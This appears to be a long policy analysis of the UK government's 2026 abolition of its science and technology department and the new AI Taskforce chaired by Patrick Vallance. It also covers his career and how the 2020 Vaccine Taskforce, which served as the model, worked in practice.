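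The Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group for research, was a mild critic of the abolition. Its executive director, Alicia Greated, saw an opportunity to align discovery research with industrial strategy. But she asked the government to protect "curiosity-led" research and to say quickly who was responsible for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. Anderson answered the second point almost at once, telling peers that UKRI would move to BIST and that its £9.22 billion research and development budget would continue, according to Saran. This settled the immediate question of funding but did not commit the Treasury to the same figure at the 2027 spending review, when Reynolds will have to argue for research alongside his department's other priorities.

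The technology trade groups Startup Coalition and techUK argued in their open letter that closing DSIT would slow work on AISI, the Sovereign AI fund, UKRI and digital government. Dom Hallas, who runs Startup Coalition, accepted that AI policy was moving closer to the Prime Minister but doubted that three departments would deliver more easily than one. Ministers pointed to Narayan's right to attend Cabinet, though this defence depends on him keeping his job. Their reply partly reassured Hallas, who still called the abolition "clearly a bad thing" but thought that if anyone could make up for it, Narayan could.

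Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the Lords that any reorganisation of this kind takes twelve months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". He asked for assurances that AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit would keep up their momentum. In reply, Anderson again cited Narayan's new position and did not dispute the twelve-month figure.

Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked whether the reorganisation meant that Britain would concentrate on the parts of AI where it had an advantage. He said that the leading companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year, and that British public spending was roughly 0.3 per cent of that, or about £1.5 billion. Anderson replied that technology-led growth was a priority. An AI strategy would have to answer Dixon's question, so it now falls to the Taskforce.

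Few people defended the decision to put GDS in DCMS. The peer writing in Computer Weekly argued that GDS had built its authority by being close enough to the centre to impose standards on departments that would otherwise have ignored it. From DCMS it could only try to persuade them. Dunlop's point about its record in the Cabinet Office suggests that being close to the centre was never enough, but moving further away seems unlikely to help.

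### What reorganisations cost

Dunlop warns that a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once new computer systems, pay rises to align salaries and lower productivity are included. That is well above the Institute for Government's usual estimate of up to about £50 million for a new department or a mid-sized merger. Neither figure is an estimate for DSIT. Splitting a department three ways probably costs more than merging it whole, because its staff have to fit into three sets of systems and pay scales. On the other hand, the predecessors of BIST and DCMS ran much of their new work before 2023.

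DSIT's own recent history is a better guide to the disruption. Kyle moved GDS into the department in July 2024 to create a "digital centre of government". Onwurah's committee later found, as Trendall reported, that shifting priorities and operational delays from the move had "hamstrung delivery" of the plan for digital government that ministers published in early 2025. The move was therefore only one cause of the delay, but it held up work that it was supposed to speed up.

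Laura Gilbert, a former director of i.AI, said that the people who had moved in the previous reorganisation were only just getting their new laptops in July 2026, two years after the move. The government then announced that they would be moving again. She accused ministers of doing "the exact same thing the last two governments did to the exact same people".

In an earlier move into DSIT, a dedicated team used the lessons of a 2010 report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. There was much less time to prepare for the 2026 change, since nobody had signed off the plans on the morning that Burnham took office.

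The committee had also concluded that the digital centre should have been in the Cabinet Office rather than DSIT. It did not recommend moving the centre back, because it thought another move at that stage of the parliament was unrealistic. Burnham then moved GDS to a department the committee had not suggested.

If the new arrangements also take two years to settle, they would not be settled until the summer of 2028, about a year before the latest date for a general election, and Tarassenko's figure of twelve months would be too low. The delay matters because the Taskforce needs GDS's engineers for adoption and BIST's officials for growth while many of them are still changing departments.

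### The letter of 8 September

For weeks after the announcement, DSIT's staff did not know for certain which departments they would move to. The press had published a list of which teams would go where, but the government had not confirmed it. On 3 August (UK Parliament, *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office*, 2026), Onwurah wrote to Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy. She asked them to say by 21 August whether the list was accurate, when each team would finish its move, and whether there would still be ministers dedicated to digital infrastructure and online safety.

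The three ministers replied on 8 September, seven weeks after the reorganisation and eighteen days after her deadline. They admitted that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department and that some staff were waiting to learn where they would work. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) adds that some corporate functions were also unsettled. Corporate functions are services that every department needs, such as personnel, finance and computing. The ministers expected to finalise everything by the end of September.

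The state of the receiving departments that month suggests this was ambitious. DCMS's chart of senior managers still had two chief operating officer posts, each with its own personnel team. One post was for the old DCMS, and the other, which was vacant, was for its share of DSIT. The chart labelled strategy, communications, analysis and legal staff as coming from both departments. BIST still had an interim permanent secretary on 18 September, ten days after the government named Cat Little for the job.

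The government does not appear to have announced since then that the transfers are complete, or where the last policy areas went. Most of those areas have probably been assigned to a department by now. Shared finance and computer systems usually take longer than deciding who is in charge, and the experience of 2024 gives little reason to expect otherwise this time.

### The hearing of 15 September

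Onwurah's committee took evidence on the abolition a week after the letter. The Commons was due to agree on 14 September to turn it back into the Science and Technology Committee, as it was called before 2023, and to create a separate committee for BIST. Onwurah's committee would then officially cover only the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Parliament now lists it under the old name. It can still invite Narayan or Vallance, but it is no longer the lead committee for any department with a large share of AI policy.

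According to UK Parliament's *15 September 2026* (2026), the committee planned to ask how the split would affect DSIT's areas of responsibility, with the new Taskforce and UKRI likely to come up. It called six witnesses in three pairs:

- Simon Kaye of Re:State, a think tank that works on reforming government, and Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government
- Alicia Greated and Sir Paul Nurse, for the research community
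- Laura Gilbert, now at the Tony Blair Institute, and Dom Hallas, for technology and start-ups

Several of them had already taken public positions. Thomas had supported an office for the Prime Minister as long as it delegated what other departments could do. Nurse and Greated had been cautious about the merger with business in July and had focused on the terms for science. Hallas and Gilbert had been the most critical, and their objections bear most directly on the Taskforce. Gilbert, for example, thought ministers should have asked what had gone wrong before moving everybody again.

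The committee held the hearing as a one-off session outside any formal inquiry. It published the transcripts on 24 September, according to the record of the session, which is also called *Machinery of Government changes*. Such a session need not lead to a report, and without a report the government has no recommendations to answer.

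## Patrick Vallance's route to the chair

Lord Vallance, the Taskforce's chair, was science minister at DSIT throughout Keir Starmer's premiership. Before that he was a hospital doctor, a professor of medicine, a drug company executive and the government's chief scientific adviser. He has worked on technology policy for several years, but his field is medicine, not computing.

### Medicine and GSK

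Vallance taught at St George's Hospital Medical School in London until 1995, when he became a professor at University College London (UCL), according to *Farewell Patrick Vallance*, Coe's assessment of his record for the higher education website Wonkhe. He studied diseases of the blood vessels, treated patients as an NHS consultant and led UCL's Division of Medicine. Some of his research used large databases of electronic health records, which is probably the closest his scientific work came to AI.

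In May 2006 he joined the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) as head of drug discovery. He was its president of research and development from 2012 to 2017 and a member of its board. According to his official biography, *Lord Vallance*, many new medicines for diseases from cancer to HIV won approval in those years. Most potential drugs fail, so a head of research has to decide which projects to stop. That experience could help in a government that wants to use AI everywhere and will have to drop the tools that don't work.

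### What a chief scientific adviser can do

Vallance was Government Chief Scientific Adviser from April 2018 to April 2023. In this senior civil service post he advised the Prime Minister and Cabinet on science, ran the Government Office for Science and led a network of scientific advisers in the departments. The post also involves chairing SAGE, a group of scientists who assess the evidence for ministers in an emergency, which Vallance did throughout the Covid-19 pandemic. He became well known from the televised press conferences. He also helped to set up the Vaccine Taskforce. The Cabinet Office credits him with leading it, but Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, was its chair.

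An adviser can tell ministers what the evidence supports and how uncertain it is, but he cannot make policy, and as a civil servant he cannot campaign against a decision he dislikes. Ministers can also make decisions without consulting him. In November 2023 Vallance told the public inquiry into the pandemic that the scientists had not known about Eat Out to Help Out, the August 2020 scheme of restaurant discounts, until ministers announced it.

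In July 2024, Starmer made Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, science minister and a life peer, a member of the House of Lords whose title is not inherited. Unlike an adviser, a minister can decide policy, but must answer for it in Parliament and defend the government's other decisions.

His present job is closer to the first than to the second. He can advise Burnham, but Narayan decides policy and Ilott manages the staff. The main difference is that a chief scientific adviser is supposed to be detached, whereas Vallance promised in the Cabinet Office announcement to "make sure we deliver" on AI's potential. That promise gives him some reason to be hopeful about a tool that an adviser would doubt.

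### The 2023 review of technology regulation

In late 2022 Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor, asked Vallance to examine how Britain regulated new technologies. The Treasury published the part on digital technologies in March 2023 as the *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, and the government accepted all its recommendations. That report is the fullest public statement of Vallance's views on AI policy from before he became a minister.

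Vallance argued that regulation should change as a technology matures. When a technology is new, Britain should keep its rules flexible and be willing to differ from other countries. As companies begin to expand, regulators should let them experiment and learn from the results. Once the technology is established, Britain should align its rules with those of other countries so that its companies can sell abroad.

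He made three main recommendations on AI:

- Regulators should open a joint "sandbox" within six months. In a sandbox, companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. A joint one would help a company whose product falls under several regulators, such as a medical app that also handles personal data.
- The government should settle how copyright law applies to generative AI, which produces text and images. Vallance wanted AI companies to be able to mine available text, images and data, with existing copyright law protecting owners against copying in what the systems produce.
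- Companies should have easier access to public data, and public bodies should share and link more of their own.

The results were modest. Instead of a sandbox, a group of four regulators opened a one-year pilot of an advice service for AI and digital companies in April 2024. Talks between AI companies and the creative industries over a voluntary code on copyright had collapsed a couple of months earlier. The third recommendation is the most relevant to the Taskforce, because an AI tool that helps job centre staff will often need records that another public body holds.

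The review was about growth, and Vallance treated regulation mainly as something that could help or hinder new companies. He said little about the dangers of the most advanced models, which became a much bigger political issue later that year.

After leaving the adviser's post, he stayed on the board of ARIA, the agency for high-risk research. The government announced this in June 2023 in *Sir Patrick Vallance to continue serving on ARIA Board*.

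### AI policy as a minister

Other DSIT ministers, including Narayan, were mainly responsible for AI, but Vallance often spoke on it for the government. In January 2025 he gave a speech on AI and work to the Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity, which published the text as *Lord Patrick Vallance Speech at Pissarides Review Final Conference*. He said that, for most AI systems, regulation should apply "at the point of use". Under this approach, existing regulators would apply their own rules. For example, the medicines regulator would assess a diagnostic tool, and the financial regulator would assess a system for approving loans.

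He made an exception for the most powerful models. In a Lords debate on the government's plan for AI, he said that ministers would keep a manifesto promise to place binding requirements on the companies that develop them (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*). He also wanted a stronger AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. This went further than his 2023 review. But peers were still asking about legislation that July, when Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, questioned him about it (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

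Vallance also defended a government consultation on copyright, almost two years after he had called for a clear position on the issue. The government was consulting on a "rights reservation" model, under which AI companies could train their systems on published work unless the owner had opted out. Peers had just voted for amendments on copyright, and in a debate on 30 January 2025 Vallance acknowledged the strength of their feeling, according to Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025).

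The IFOW speech also contains his most detailed public remarks on AI in the workplace. He said AI should give people more time for the things only humans can do, "especially human-human interaction", and should not aim simply to displace them. Women held 22 per cent of AI-related jobs, against 48 per cent of jobs overall, and he wanted more students from different backgrounds to study AI. He also promised a consultation on making employers negotiate with unions or staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology. The public sector is heavily unionised, so the Taskforce will probably need his thinking about workers as much as his enthusiasm for growth.

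He spent most of his time on research policy. Times Higher Education credits him with securing £86 billion for public research and development between 2026 and 2030, including £38.6 billion for UKRI. He also divided research funding into "three buckets": curiosity-driven research, applied research and support for companies that do a lot of research. UKRI's chief executive is now reorganising the funder around these categories. Vallance was also interested in the government as a customer. According to UK Parliament, he told a Commons committee about a new £25 million fund that he hoped would attract private investment, partly because public bodies might buy the results.

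In September 2025 he took on nuclear energy, which made him a minister in the energy department as well as DSIT.

Coe thinks Vallance extended his department's influence "over all parts of government", although he was, by his own admission, not a very comfortable politician. The Taskforce needs that kind of influence more than anything else. Coe also writes that Vallance left his work half finished, with the push for universities to "do less research better" still lacking a coherent plan. His clearest success was winning money from the Treasury. Getting independent institutions to change how they work was harder, and getting hospitals and councils to adopt AI looks more like that task than like winning money.

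The appointment also reversed his relationship with Narayan, who was a rank below him at DSIT and now leads the unit that Vallance chairs.

### Resignation and return

Vallance resigned on Monday 20 July 2026, the day Burnham took office. Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance quits as science minister* (2026) was the first report, at 14:20. Downing Street confirmed DSIT's closure later that day, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). UKTN's *Vallance appointed chair of new PM’s AI taskforce* gives the same order. *Statement on HM Government Changes* (2026), from the university group Research Plus, incorrectly says he stood down "following the abolition".

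Vallance's official biography lists him as a minister until 22 July. That date probably reflects the paperwork, since his own statement came out on 20 July. The Cabinet Office announced his new posts on Friday 24 July, so he was out of government for four days, or two by the official record.

In his statement Vallance wrote that he was leaving "for personal reasons" after nearly a decade in government, and he does not appear to have explained further. There is no public evidence that he left in protest at the closure of DSIT, although the timing could suggest it, and he soon accepted a job in the structure that replaced the department. The same statement wished Burnham well and promised to keep helping "in a non-ministerial capacity", so his return was less of a reversal than it looked. He may already have discussed a role with Burnham's team.

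### The Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor

On the same day, Vallance also became chair of the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, a partnership that aims to turn the area into a centre for science and technology companies. He had been its ministerial champion since January 2025.

Computer Weekly's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* lists investments that Vallance promoted as minister, including East West Rail, a railway between Oxford and Cambridge, and an AI Growth Zone at Culham, near Oxford, where the government wants data centres built faster. The area also needs roads and houses. As chair, Vallance controls none of these, so, as with the Taskforce, he will have to persuade departments and councils to act, and he can no longer do so as a fellow minister.

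The two jobs may also conflict. Burnham wants AI to bring growth "in every postcode", and Oxford and Cambridge are already among the most prosperous cities in the country. If the Taskforce had to choose between a data centre at Culham, near Oxford, and one in the north-east, its chair would have a public duty to promote Culham.

### Hours, pay and conflicts of interest

The government has not said which appointment rules apply to either of Vallance's posts. The closest fit is a "direct ministerial appointment", in which a minister chooses someone for a short, specific role, usually without open competition. The Cabinet Office's Propriety and Ethics Team set out the rules for these appointments in *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), a month before he got the job.

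Under the guidance, such an appointment usually lasts less than eighteen months and can be extended once by up to the same length. The work is normally unpaid, though the department's permanent secretary can agree to a reasonable fee. The appointee cannot hold executive authority, and a senior civil servant keeps control of the budget. The minister can end the appointment at any time.

Under the guidance, the department should also publish the terms of reference, expected hours, end date and any pay when it announces the appointment. The Cabinet Office announcement of 24 July included none of these. The guidance allows exemptions, for example for national security, and a looser arrangement for outsiders on departmental taskforces. Neither seems likely to apply to the chair of the Prime Minister's unit.

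Comparable posts vary widely. In December 2025 ministers listed DSIT's direct appointments in a written answer, Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025):

| Person | Post | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, AI Safety Institute | 10 days a year |
| Lord Willetts | Chair, Regulatory Innovation Office | 36 days a year |
| Matt Clifford | Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | 1 day a week |
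| Steve Bates | Executive chair, Office for Life Sciences | Full-time |

Clifford's post was unpaid, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). Vallance has two chairs to fill, so he probably can't work full-time on AI. At ten days a year, he would be little more than a figurehead. If he worked two or three days a week, he could follow the Taskforce's work closely and take problems to Burnham early.

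A direct appointee must declare private interests before starting and stand aside from any decision in which they have a financial stake. For a high-profile role, a senior official should also interview the candidate about possible conflicts. Vallance already chairs the foundation that awards the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, which seems unlikely to cause trouble. The choice between Culham and the north-east would be more awkward, because both of his duties there are public, while the rules are about clashes between public duties and private interests.

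As a former minister, he is also subject to the *Business Appointment Rules for ministers*. Until July 2028, he must seek advice from the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards before taking a new job, and must follow it. The rules are mainly meant for outside work, so they would matter most if an AI or drug company wanted to hire him.

### Reactions

Burnham called Vallance "a true public servant" with a record of delivery, and Narayan praised his mix of science and government experience. Few people outside government seem to have commented on the appointment. Most public assessments of Vallance date from his resignation, when people did not yet know he would return by Friday.

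Scientists were sorry to see Vallance go. Sir Paul Nurse of the Royal Society called him "an outstanding voice for science in Government", in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Lord Vallance resigning as Science Minister*. Sir John Hardy, a neuroscientist at UCL, had found it reassuring that someone "with the ear of the PM" understood science and medicine. Richard Torbett, who runs the drug industry's trade body, thought Vallance had begun to improve Britain's reputation abroad as a place for life sciences. The biotechnology trade publication BioCentury called his exit a "body blow" in the headline of *Science Minister Vallance out* (2026).

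These are warm tributes from people who worked with him, but many of them run organisations that depend on public research money or on the policies he made. The Science Media Centre noted that everyone it quoted could appear to have a stake. They were also judging him as a science minister, so hardly any of them mentioned AI, and none discussed whether he could get a government department to use it.

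The journalist Ian Birrell made the harshest criticism in UnHerd (2026), two days before the new appointment. He was glad to see Vallance leave, and accused him of helping to suppress debate about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Birrell writes that early in the pandemic Vallance privately told the intelligence agencies that some scientists suspected a laboratory origin, but in public called an engineered virus very unlikely. In 2025 Vallance told the BBC that he still thought natural spread from animals was the most plausible explanation.

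Birrell overstates his case by calling the natural-origin theory "discredited". Many virologists still favour it, and American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. It is also not necessarily dishonest to pass on a suspicion in private while doubting it in public. His complaint about secrecy is stronger. He requested Vallance's correspondence on the virus's origins under the Freedom of Information Act and received 32 emails with almost every word blacked out. The same Act covers the Taskforce's papers and lets officials withhold material about how ministers make policy, which could include most of what Vallance writes to Burnham.

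## The Vaccine Taskforce of 2020

Some coverage of the AI Taskforce confused the Vaccine Taskforce, on which it was modelled, with a different unit. Computer Weekly opened its report on Vallance's appointment by saying that the government was taking best practices from the "Covid-19 Taskforce". The same mix-up had already appeared in the headline of a news story about the Vaccine Taskforce in the medical journal BMJ, *Covid-19 taskforce called for a new national vaccine agency* (Wise, 2024).

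The Vaccine Taskforce, in the business department (BEIS), found and bought vaccines and paid for factories to make them. The Covid-19 Taskforce, in the Cabinet Office, collected data and advice from across government and prepared options for the Prime Minister on lockdowns and other restrictions. Vallance came from the Vaccine Taskforce and Ilott from the Covid-19 Taskforce.

### Who ran the Vaccine Taskforce

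The Cabinet Office overstated Vallance's part when it credited him with leading the Vaccine Taskforce and delivering the vaccination programme. He can reasonably be called the taskforce's founder, and he co-led it for its first month. But Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, chaired it when it chose and bought the vaccines, and the NHS and the health department ran the vaccination programme, which was separate from the taskforce.

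*First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2025), her evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic, gives the fullest account of the early weeks. Bingham believes Vallance established the taskforce in March 2020 because he wanted a dedicated team outside the health department. BEIS supplied a few civil servants under a director, Alexandra Jones. They knew little about the drug industry, so Vallance set up and chaired an external board of scientists and industry experts, which advised them by video call every two weeks. Bingham joined that board in April. On 17 April Alok Sharma, the Business Secretary, officially launched the taskforce, led by Vallance and Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer.

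A member of the expert advisory group told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that, after an initial meeting, this first version of the taskforce seemed to risk becoming a "talking shop". The witness thought it developed a clear mission once Bingham and Clive Dix, another biotechnology executive, had arrived. Bingham had concluded that the government needed people from industry working inside it, not just advising it, and Vallance agreed.

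On 5 May Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, asked Bingham on Boris Johnson's behalf to become full-time chair. She accepted the next day, on several conditions:

- a clear mandate and a direct reporting line to the Prime Minister
- a base in BEIS, with rapid decisions
- a dedicated budget from across government
- a term of six months
- advance approval of all communications

Her letter of appointment, dated 15 May, largely reflected these terms. She took no pay.

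The cabinet secretary chose Nick Elliott, who had a military background and came from defence procurement, as director general. Bingham recruited the industry experts, while Elliott built the civil service team and made sure everything was legal and followed procedure. The two had never met before, according to Diplomat Magazine's *Westminster Reflections*. Dix became Bingham's deputy and then chaired the taskforce from December 2020 to April 2021, as his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry shows. The official history, the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023), goes from Bingham to Sir Richard Sykes without mentioning Dix's time as chair.

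### Choosing the vaccines

Johnson gave Bingham three objectives: to secure vaccines for the UK, to help distribute them fairly around the world, and to prepare the country for future pandemics. In June she turned these into seven goals for the end of the year, each with a page of measurable targets. One goal was to buy rights to a range of vaccines that could protect high-priority groups by the first half of 2021.

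About 190 vaccines were in development worldwide in April 2020. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) describes how BEIS narrowed the list. Officials first dropped any vaccine that could not begin clinical trials that year, which left about 50. They then assessed the likely immune response and whether the company could deliver what it promised, reducing the list to 23. The taskforce's experts prioritised 12 of these for detailed checks on trial data and manufacturing plans, and BEIS opened commercial negotiations with six companies while it kept talking to others. By mid-November the taskforce had at least outline agreements for seven vaccines.

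The taskforce bought several vaccines because it put the chance that any one would prove safe and effective at only 5 to 10 per cent. If seven vaccines each had a 10 per cent chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it was about 30 per cent. BEIS had originally planned to buy twelve, which by the same calculation would have given a chance of between 46 and 72 per cent.

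The taskforce also spread its orders over different technologies, because vaccines of the same type are likely to fail for the same reason. Two of the seven vaccines used mRNA, which gives the body instructions for making a piece of the virus. In May 2020 no regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine for any disease. The taskforce backed the technology anyway, and the British programme came to rely mainly on it.

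The UK government's review gives the original orders and what became of them by September 2022:

| Vaccine | Type | Original order (doses) | What happened to the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 100 million | The UK used about half and offered the rest to other countries |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | 40 million | Rose to 189 million |
| Moderna | mRNA | 17 million | Rose to 77 million |
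| Novavax | Protein | 60 million | Fell to between 1 and 16 million |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | 60 million | Fell to 7.5 million |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 30 million | Fell to 20 million, all for donation |
| Valneva | Inactivated virus | 60 million | Cancelled |

The British regulator approved at least six of the seven vaccines, far more than the taskforce's odds implied. The experts may have chosen well, or the odds may have been too pessimistic. Three of the vaccines accounted for almost all the doses given in Britain, and nobody could have known in the summer of 2020 which three they would be.

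### Paying before the results

A government normally buys a vaccine after the regulator has approved it. In 2020 that would have meant waiting for the trials to end, then for factories to start production, and then for richer or quicker buyers to receive their doses. The taskforce instead signed contracts while the trials were still running. Companies could use the money to start manufacturing at once, on the understanding that they might have to throw the doses away.

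By 8 December 2020 the government had signed five contracts, for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It also had two outline agreements, which would have brought the total to 357 million doses for £3.7 billion if they had become contracts on the expected terms. The government agreed to £914 million in upfront payments under the five contracts before the regulator had approved any vaccine. If a vaccine failed, the government could recover all of its upfront payment under one contract, part of it under two, and none of it under the other two.

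Taxpayers took on a further risk through indemnities, which are promises to cover a company's costs if people harmed by its vaccine sue. Four of the five contracts did not cap these costs. BEIS also paid more for the vaccines than it had originally estimated, which was an average of £294 million per vaccine, including a margin for unexpected costs.

In exchange, the country got an early place in the queue for doses. The UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) argued in its end-of-year report that making deals early had secured early doses and given the NHS plenty of time to prepare. The Taskforce put Pfizer ahead of Moderna partly because Moderna's doses were likely to arrive up to four months later.

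### People and approvals

In December 2020 the taskforce had about 202 full-time-equivalent staff, about 80 of them from outside the civil service. Dix's team of industry specialists assessed the science and outlined a deal. Maddy McTernan, from the body that manages the government's shareholdings, then negotiated the contract. Dan Osgood, a BEIS civil servant, helped prepare the business case, and Ruth Todd, who had worked with Elliott at the Ministry of Defence, managed delivery. The taskforce's expected running cost up to 2022–23 was £91 million, compared with £6.2 billion for BEIS's whole vaccine effort.

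The approval of spending is perhaps the part of the story that people most often get wrong. The taskforce had to follow the rules like everyone else, and each investment still needed a full business case and an assessment by the department's accounting officer, the official responsible to Parliament for its money. What the government changed was the time these steps took:

- The Treasury let BEIS approve investments of up to £150 million by itself. The previous limit was £70 million.
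- The Cabinet Office raised its own limit for commercial purchases from £10 million to £50 million.
- BEIS's investment committee, which used to take four weeks over a decision, took seven to nine days over the taskforce's proposals.
- For the largest deals, four ministers sat on one panel: the business and health secretaries, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury and a Cabinet Office minister. By 8 December the panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract.

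The panel put everyone who could normally block a purchase in the same meeting. This probably saved more time than the higher limits did, because most of the vaccine contracts were too big for the limits to apply.

Bingham also had her direct line to the Prime Minister, but she wrote in her statement that she "did not, in truth, have a great deal of interaction with him", apart from occasional text messages about progress. She spoke to Sharma most weekends, and he answered to Parliament for the taskforce and its money. Her direct line to Johnson was probably still useful, because officials who might have delayed her knew that she had it and that he supported her.

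### The results

The regulator approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the NHS gave the first dose outside a clinical trial on 8 December. The UK was the first country to begin using a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine. At that point the government expected the whole effort, including deployment in England and contributions to global schemes, to cost up to £11.7 billion.

By the end of October 2021 the programme had cost £5.6 billion, including £2.9 billion for vaccines and £2.2 billion for deployment, according to Civil Service World's *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns*. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) cites an official estimate that vaccination had prevented as many as 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021. The taskforce deserves only part of the credit, since scientists invented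 the vaccines, companies made them and the NHS persuaded people to get vaccinated.

### Criticisms and replies

**Conflicts of interest.** Bingham's firm invested in biotechnology companies, her husband was a Treasury minister, and she had been at university with Johnson. There was no open competition for her post. She believes that officials considered a broad list of names and that Johnson largely made the choice himself.

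She replies that the checks were thorough. Officials examined all her business interests, and she left a company board and a university committee. Her firm agreed that its funds would not invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she was chair. It also stopped one of its funds from trading in any vaccine shares during 2020 and for a year after she left, which may have cost the investors money. This is her own account, but the restrictions were specific and some were burdensome. A ban on anyone with ties to industry would have excluded almost everybody who knew how to do the job.

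The National Audit Office found that the taskforce's experts had not scored the vaccines on a common numerical scale, which made it harder to compare the reasons for choosing each one. Officials replied that ministers were making decisions as information arrived and could not compare all the vaccines at once. The auditors agreed to leave the price of each contract out of their report because the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy was still negotiating with other companies. Officials did not settle the specific duties of the taskforce's senior responsible owner, the official accountable for its performance, until November 2020, when the taskforce had already signed most of its contracts.

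After changes to the taskforce in June 2020, Public Health England complained that its senior boards did not always include anyone who had run a vaccination campaign. NHS England said that the taskforce had regularly consulted it. Neither body had regular senior representation on the programme board until September. Meanwhile, the health department, NHS England and Public Health England had each set up a separate board to plan deployment, and the Health Secretary had to replace these with a single programme.

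**Unused doses.** Most of the Novavax and Sanofi-GSK orders, and all of the Valneva and Janssen orders, were never used in the UK. This was partly because the taskforce expected most of the vaccines to fail and so ordered more than the country needed. The government also offered to donate 100 million doses to other countries, and had delivered 84.4 million by June 2022. According to the UK government's review, weak demand abroad delayed deliveries in 2022. Poorer countries might have had more use for the doses in 2021.

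**Loss of expertise.** In December 2020 the taskforce sent ministers a plan for a permanent National Vaccines Agency, with a board and an independent chair from industry. Wise reported that the plan became public only when Dix gave it to a Commons committee more than three years later. The government closed the taskforce in September 2022 without creating the agency. Vaccine buying became a permanent function of the UK Health Security Agency, and the work on British manufacturing moved to the Office for Life Sciences.

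Dix thought the country still lacked factories. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) cites his evidence about a failed attempt to have GSK make Covid-19 vaccines in Britain, and about the failure of the Vaccine Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire. BEIS had committed £93 million to finishing and expanding the centre. But the taskforce spent more than £405 million on manufacturing, with some success. A plant run by Oxford Biomedica made the substance for over 76 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine. The government also signed a partnership with Moderna in 2022 for a research and manufacturing centre.

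### The Covid-19 Inquiry's verdict

Baroness Hallett, the inquiry's chair, published her report on vaccines and treatments in April 2026. She called the work of the temporary taskforces "excellent", singled out the Vaccine Taskforce, and wanted the government to be ready to set up similar units quickly in another pandemic. She also endorsed paying for a wide range of vaccines, knowing that some would fail. In her *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett credited the taskforces along with other factors, including decades of earlier research, Britain's existing clinical trials network and a flexible regulator.

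Her main answer to the loss of expertise was an advisory panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's readiness, much less than the agency the taskforce had asked for. "We must not allow it to wither," she wrote of the capability the country had in 2020.

In closing statements to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, one speaker contrasted the vaccine programme with the "slower" and "more bureaucratic" search for treatments, and said that people with weak immune systems, whom vaccines often could not protect, had been left behind. Treatments had a taskforce too, in the same government. The comparison is rough, because finding drugs is a different scientific problem, and a British trial did identify dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK by March 2021. But it suggests that calling something a taskforce does little unless the Prime Minister also gives it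 money and priority.

### The case for copying it

Several governments have tried to use the model in other fields. LSE's *Mission Possible* (2023) records that in 2022 a new Prime Minister announced four health "missions" modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, covering cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction. Rishi Sunak's government applied the model to AI in 2023.

In March 2021, government advisers on the Industrial Strategy Council argued that the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine was an experiment in "mission-orientated" industrial policy, in which the state picks a goal and helps companies reach it. They thought it held lessons for innovation after the pandemic, according to Research Professional News' *Industrial Strategy Council finds lessons for the future*. Their argument concerns getting a new product made, so it suits the AI Taskforce's work on growth better than its work on adoption.

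In a lecture at Oxford, published as *2021 Kate Bingham Romanes Lecture*, Bingham asked whether lessons from "wartime" might improve how a "peacetime" government works. She complained that Whitehall cared too much about following slow formal processes. This problem is not specific to vaccines, and anyone who has tried to sell software to a British department would probably recognise it.

Much of the research on what made the taskforce succeed relies on accounts from the people who ran it. *Lessons from the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce*, for instance, draws on interviews with three of its senior members, including Todd. Insiders know which decisions mattered at the time, but they are less well placed to say whether another kind of organisation would have done as well.

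### The case against

In early 2026 Darren Jones, a senior minister in Keir Starmer's government, announced a set of taskforces with freedom to hire and buy more quickly and a direct line to No 10. He gave the Vaccine Taskforce and the recovery of the Passport Office as examples. In *Government taskforces are not a long-term solution*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, Keenan pointed out that these had succeeded in different ways. The Vaccine Taskforce took big risks and used outside experts and their contacts. Abi Tierney turned round the Passport Office through "granular detail", fixing a system that had gone wrong.

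Keenan also cited a counter-example from the pandemic, the purchase of protective equipment for health workers. The government bought it much as it bought vaccines, outside its normal systems and with a high tolerance for risk, and the result was a scandal. She argued that if it takes a special team to get anything done, the ordinary system needs to change, but she accepted that taskforces could help with a small number of well-defined problems.

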